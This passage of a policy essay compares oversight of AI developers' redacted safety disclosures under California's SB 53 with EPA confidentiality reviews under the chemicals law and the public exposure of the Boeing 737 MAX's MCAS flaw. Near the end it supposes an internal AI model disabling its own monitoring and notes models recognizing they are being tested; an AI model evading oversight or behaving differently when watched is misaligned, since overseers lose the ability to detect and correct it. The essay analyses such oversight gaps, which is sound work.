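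Congress changed the chemicals law in 2016. Companies now generally have to justify their claims when they make them. The EPA must review claims about the identity of chemicals already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims, within 90 days. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results up to April 2025:

| Decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 6,483 | 61% |
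| Denied in full | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved in part | 1,168 | 11% |

The EPA therefore rejected at least part of the claims in 39 percent of the cases it decided. The share of improper claims is probably lower, because some companies may have had a real secret but justified it badly. In the EPA's first 667 decisions, however, it approved 97.8 percent of claims in whole or in part, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, so an agency can carry out mandatory reviews and still approve nearly everything, at least for a while.

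The reviews are also slow. In October 2024 the EPA still had 7,121 cases under review, according to an earlier edition of its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. At its average pace since 2016, the agency would need more than three years to finish them, even if no new ones arrived. California would have a much smaller job if it reviewed AI developers' redactions, because only about a dozen companies publish safety frameworks. Its officials would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a redaction was necessary, but they could realistically read every one.

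Under the chemicals law, many confidentiality claims made since 2016 also expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first were due to expire in June 2026, according to Mondaq. SB 53 sets no date after which a developer must publish what it redacted. An expiry date would suit AI well, since a safeguard from two or three models ago may no longer be in use.

Outsiders can sometimes get confidential chemical filings through the courts. In December 2025, a judge ordered the EPA to give 84 unredacted notices to five advocacy groups that were suing over how the agency handled filings it already had. A court order bars the groups from publishing the notices. A similar lawsuit against Cal OES would reveal less, because the filings it holds are much less detailed.

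### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In each crash, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor showed that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS to make the plane handle like earlier 737s, but had not explained it in the pilot manuals. The public learned what had gone wrong in three main ways.

| What the public learned | How it came out |
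|---|---|
| MCAS existed and could repeatedly push the nose down | Accident investigation, with data from the first plane's flight recorder |
| Boeing's safety analysis understated how far MCAS could move the tail | Current and former engineers who spoke to the Seattle Times |
| In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, with a result the pilot called catastrophic | Boeing documents that a House committee obtained |
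| In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Boeing documents that the committee obtained |
| After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix | An FAA document that the committee released |
| In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of the Boeing staff who responded, all of whom did safety checks for the FAA, reported undue pressure | A whistleblower who gave the survey to the committee |

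Accident investigators were the first to expose the problem with MCAS. Within two weeks of the first crash, flight recorder data had implicated the system and Boeing had described it to airlines. No employee is on record as having publicly warned about MCAS before then. Under the rule Dyck and colleagues used for Enron, the investigators would get the credit because they started the process that revealed the rest.

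Employees then explained why the system was so dangerous. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that MCAS could move the tail more than four times as far as Boeing's original safety analysis had stated. The newspaper had asked Boeing and the FAA about its findings a few days before the second crash and published them a week after it. The FAA already had the safety analysis but had left much of the plane's certification to Boeing's staff. A regulator can therefore hold a document for years without noticing what is wrong with it, and the same could happen with the summaries that Cal OES receives.

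Congress supplied most of the internal detail. The House Transportation Committee collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others over 18 months and published its final report in September 2020. The engineer's question from 2015 was about the weakness that later contributed to both crashes, and the public saw the question only because the committee obtained the message.

Employees revealed the most about safety culture, as they have at AI companies. The committee might not have known to ask for the 2016 survey if a whistleblower hadn't provided it. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned his superiors in June 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes and asked them to stop production. He told Congress about this in December 2019. Indonesia's final report on the first crash did not blame the factory, so Pierson's warning is better evidence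 of how managers treated concerns than of what caused the accident.

This sequence would be harder to repeat for an AI model that never leaves the company. A plane crash is public, and governments have the legal power to investigate it and recover the flight recorders. If an internal model disables its own monitoring, people outside the company may never find out. Even after a public incident, no agency has a standing duty to investigate the model. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the closest equivalent to a crash investigation so far, and it needed OpenAI's consent.

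Congress could demand documents from an AI company as it did from Boeing, but its staff would find some of them harder to interpret. Staff could understand a pilot's 10-second delay without much training, but they would need expert help to judge whether a model had recognized that it was being tested. Many of the people best able to help work for the few companies that build such models.
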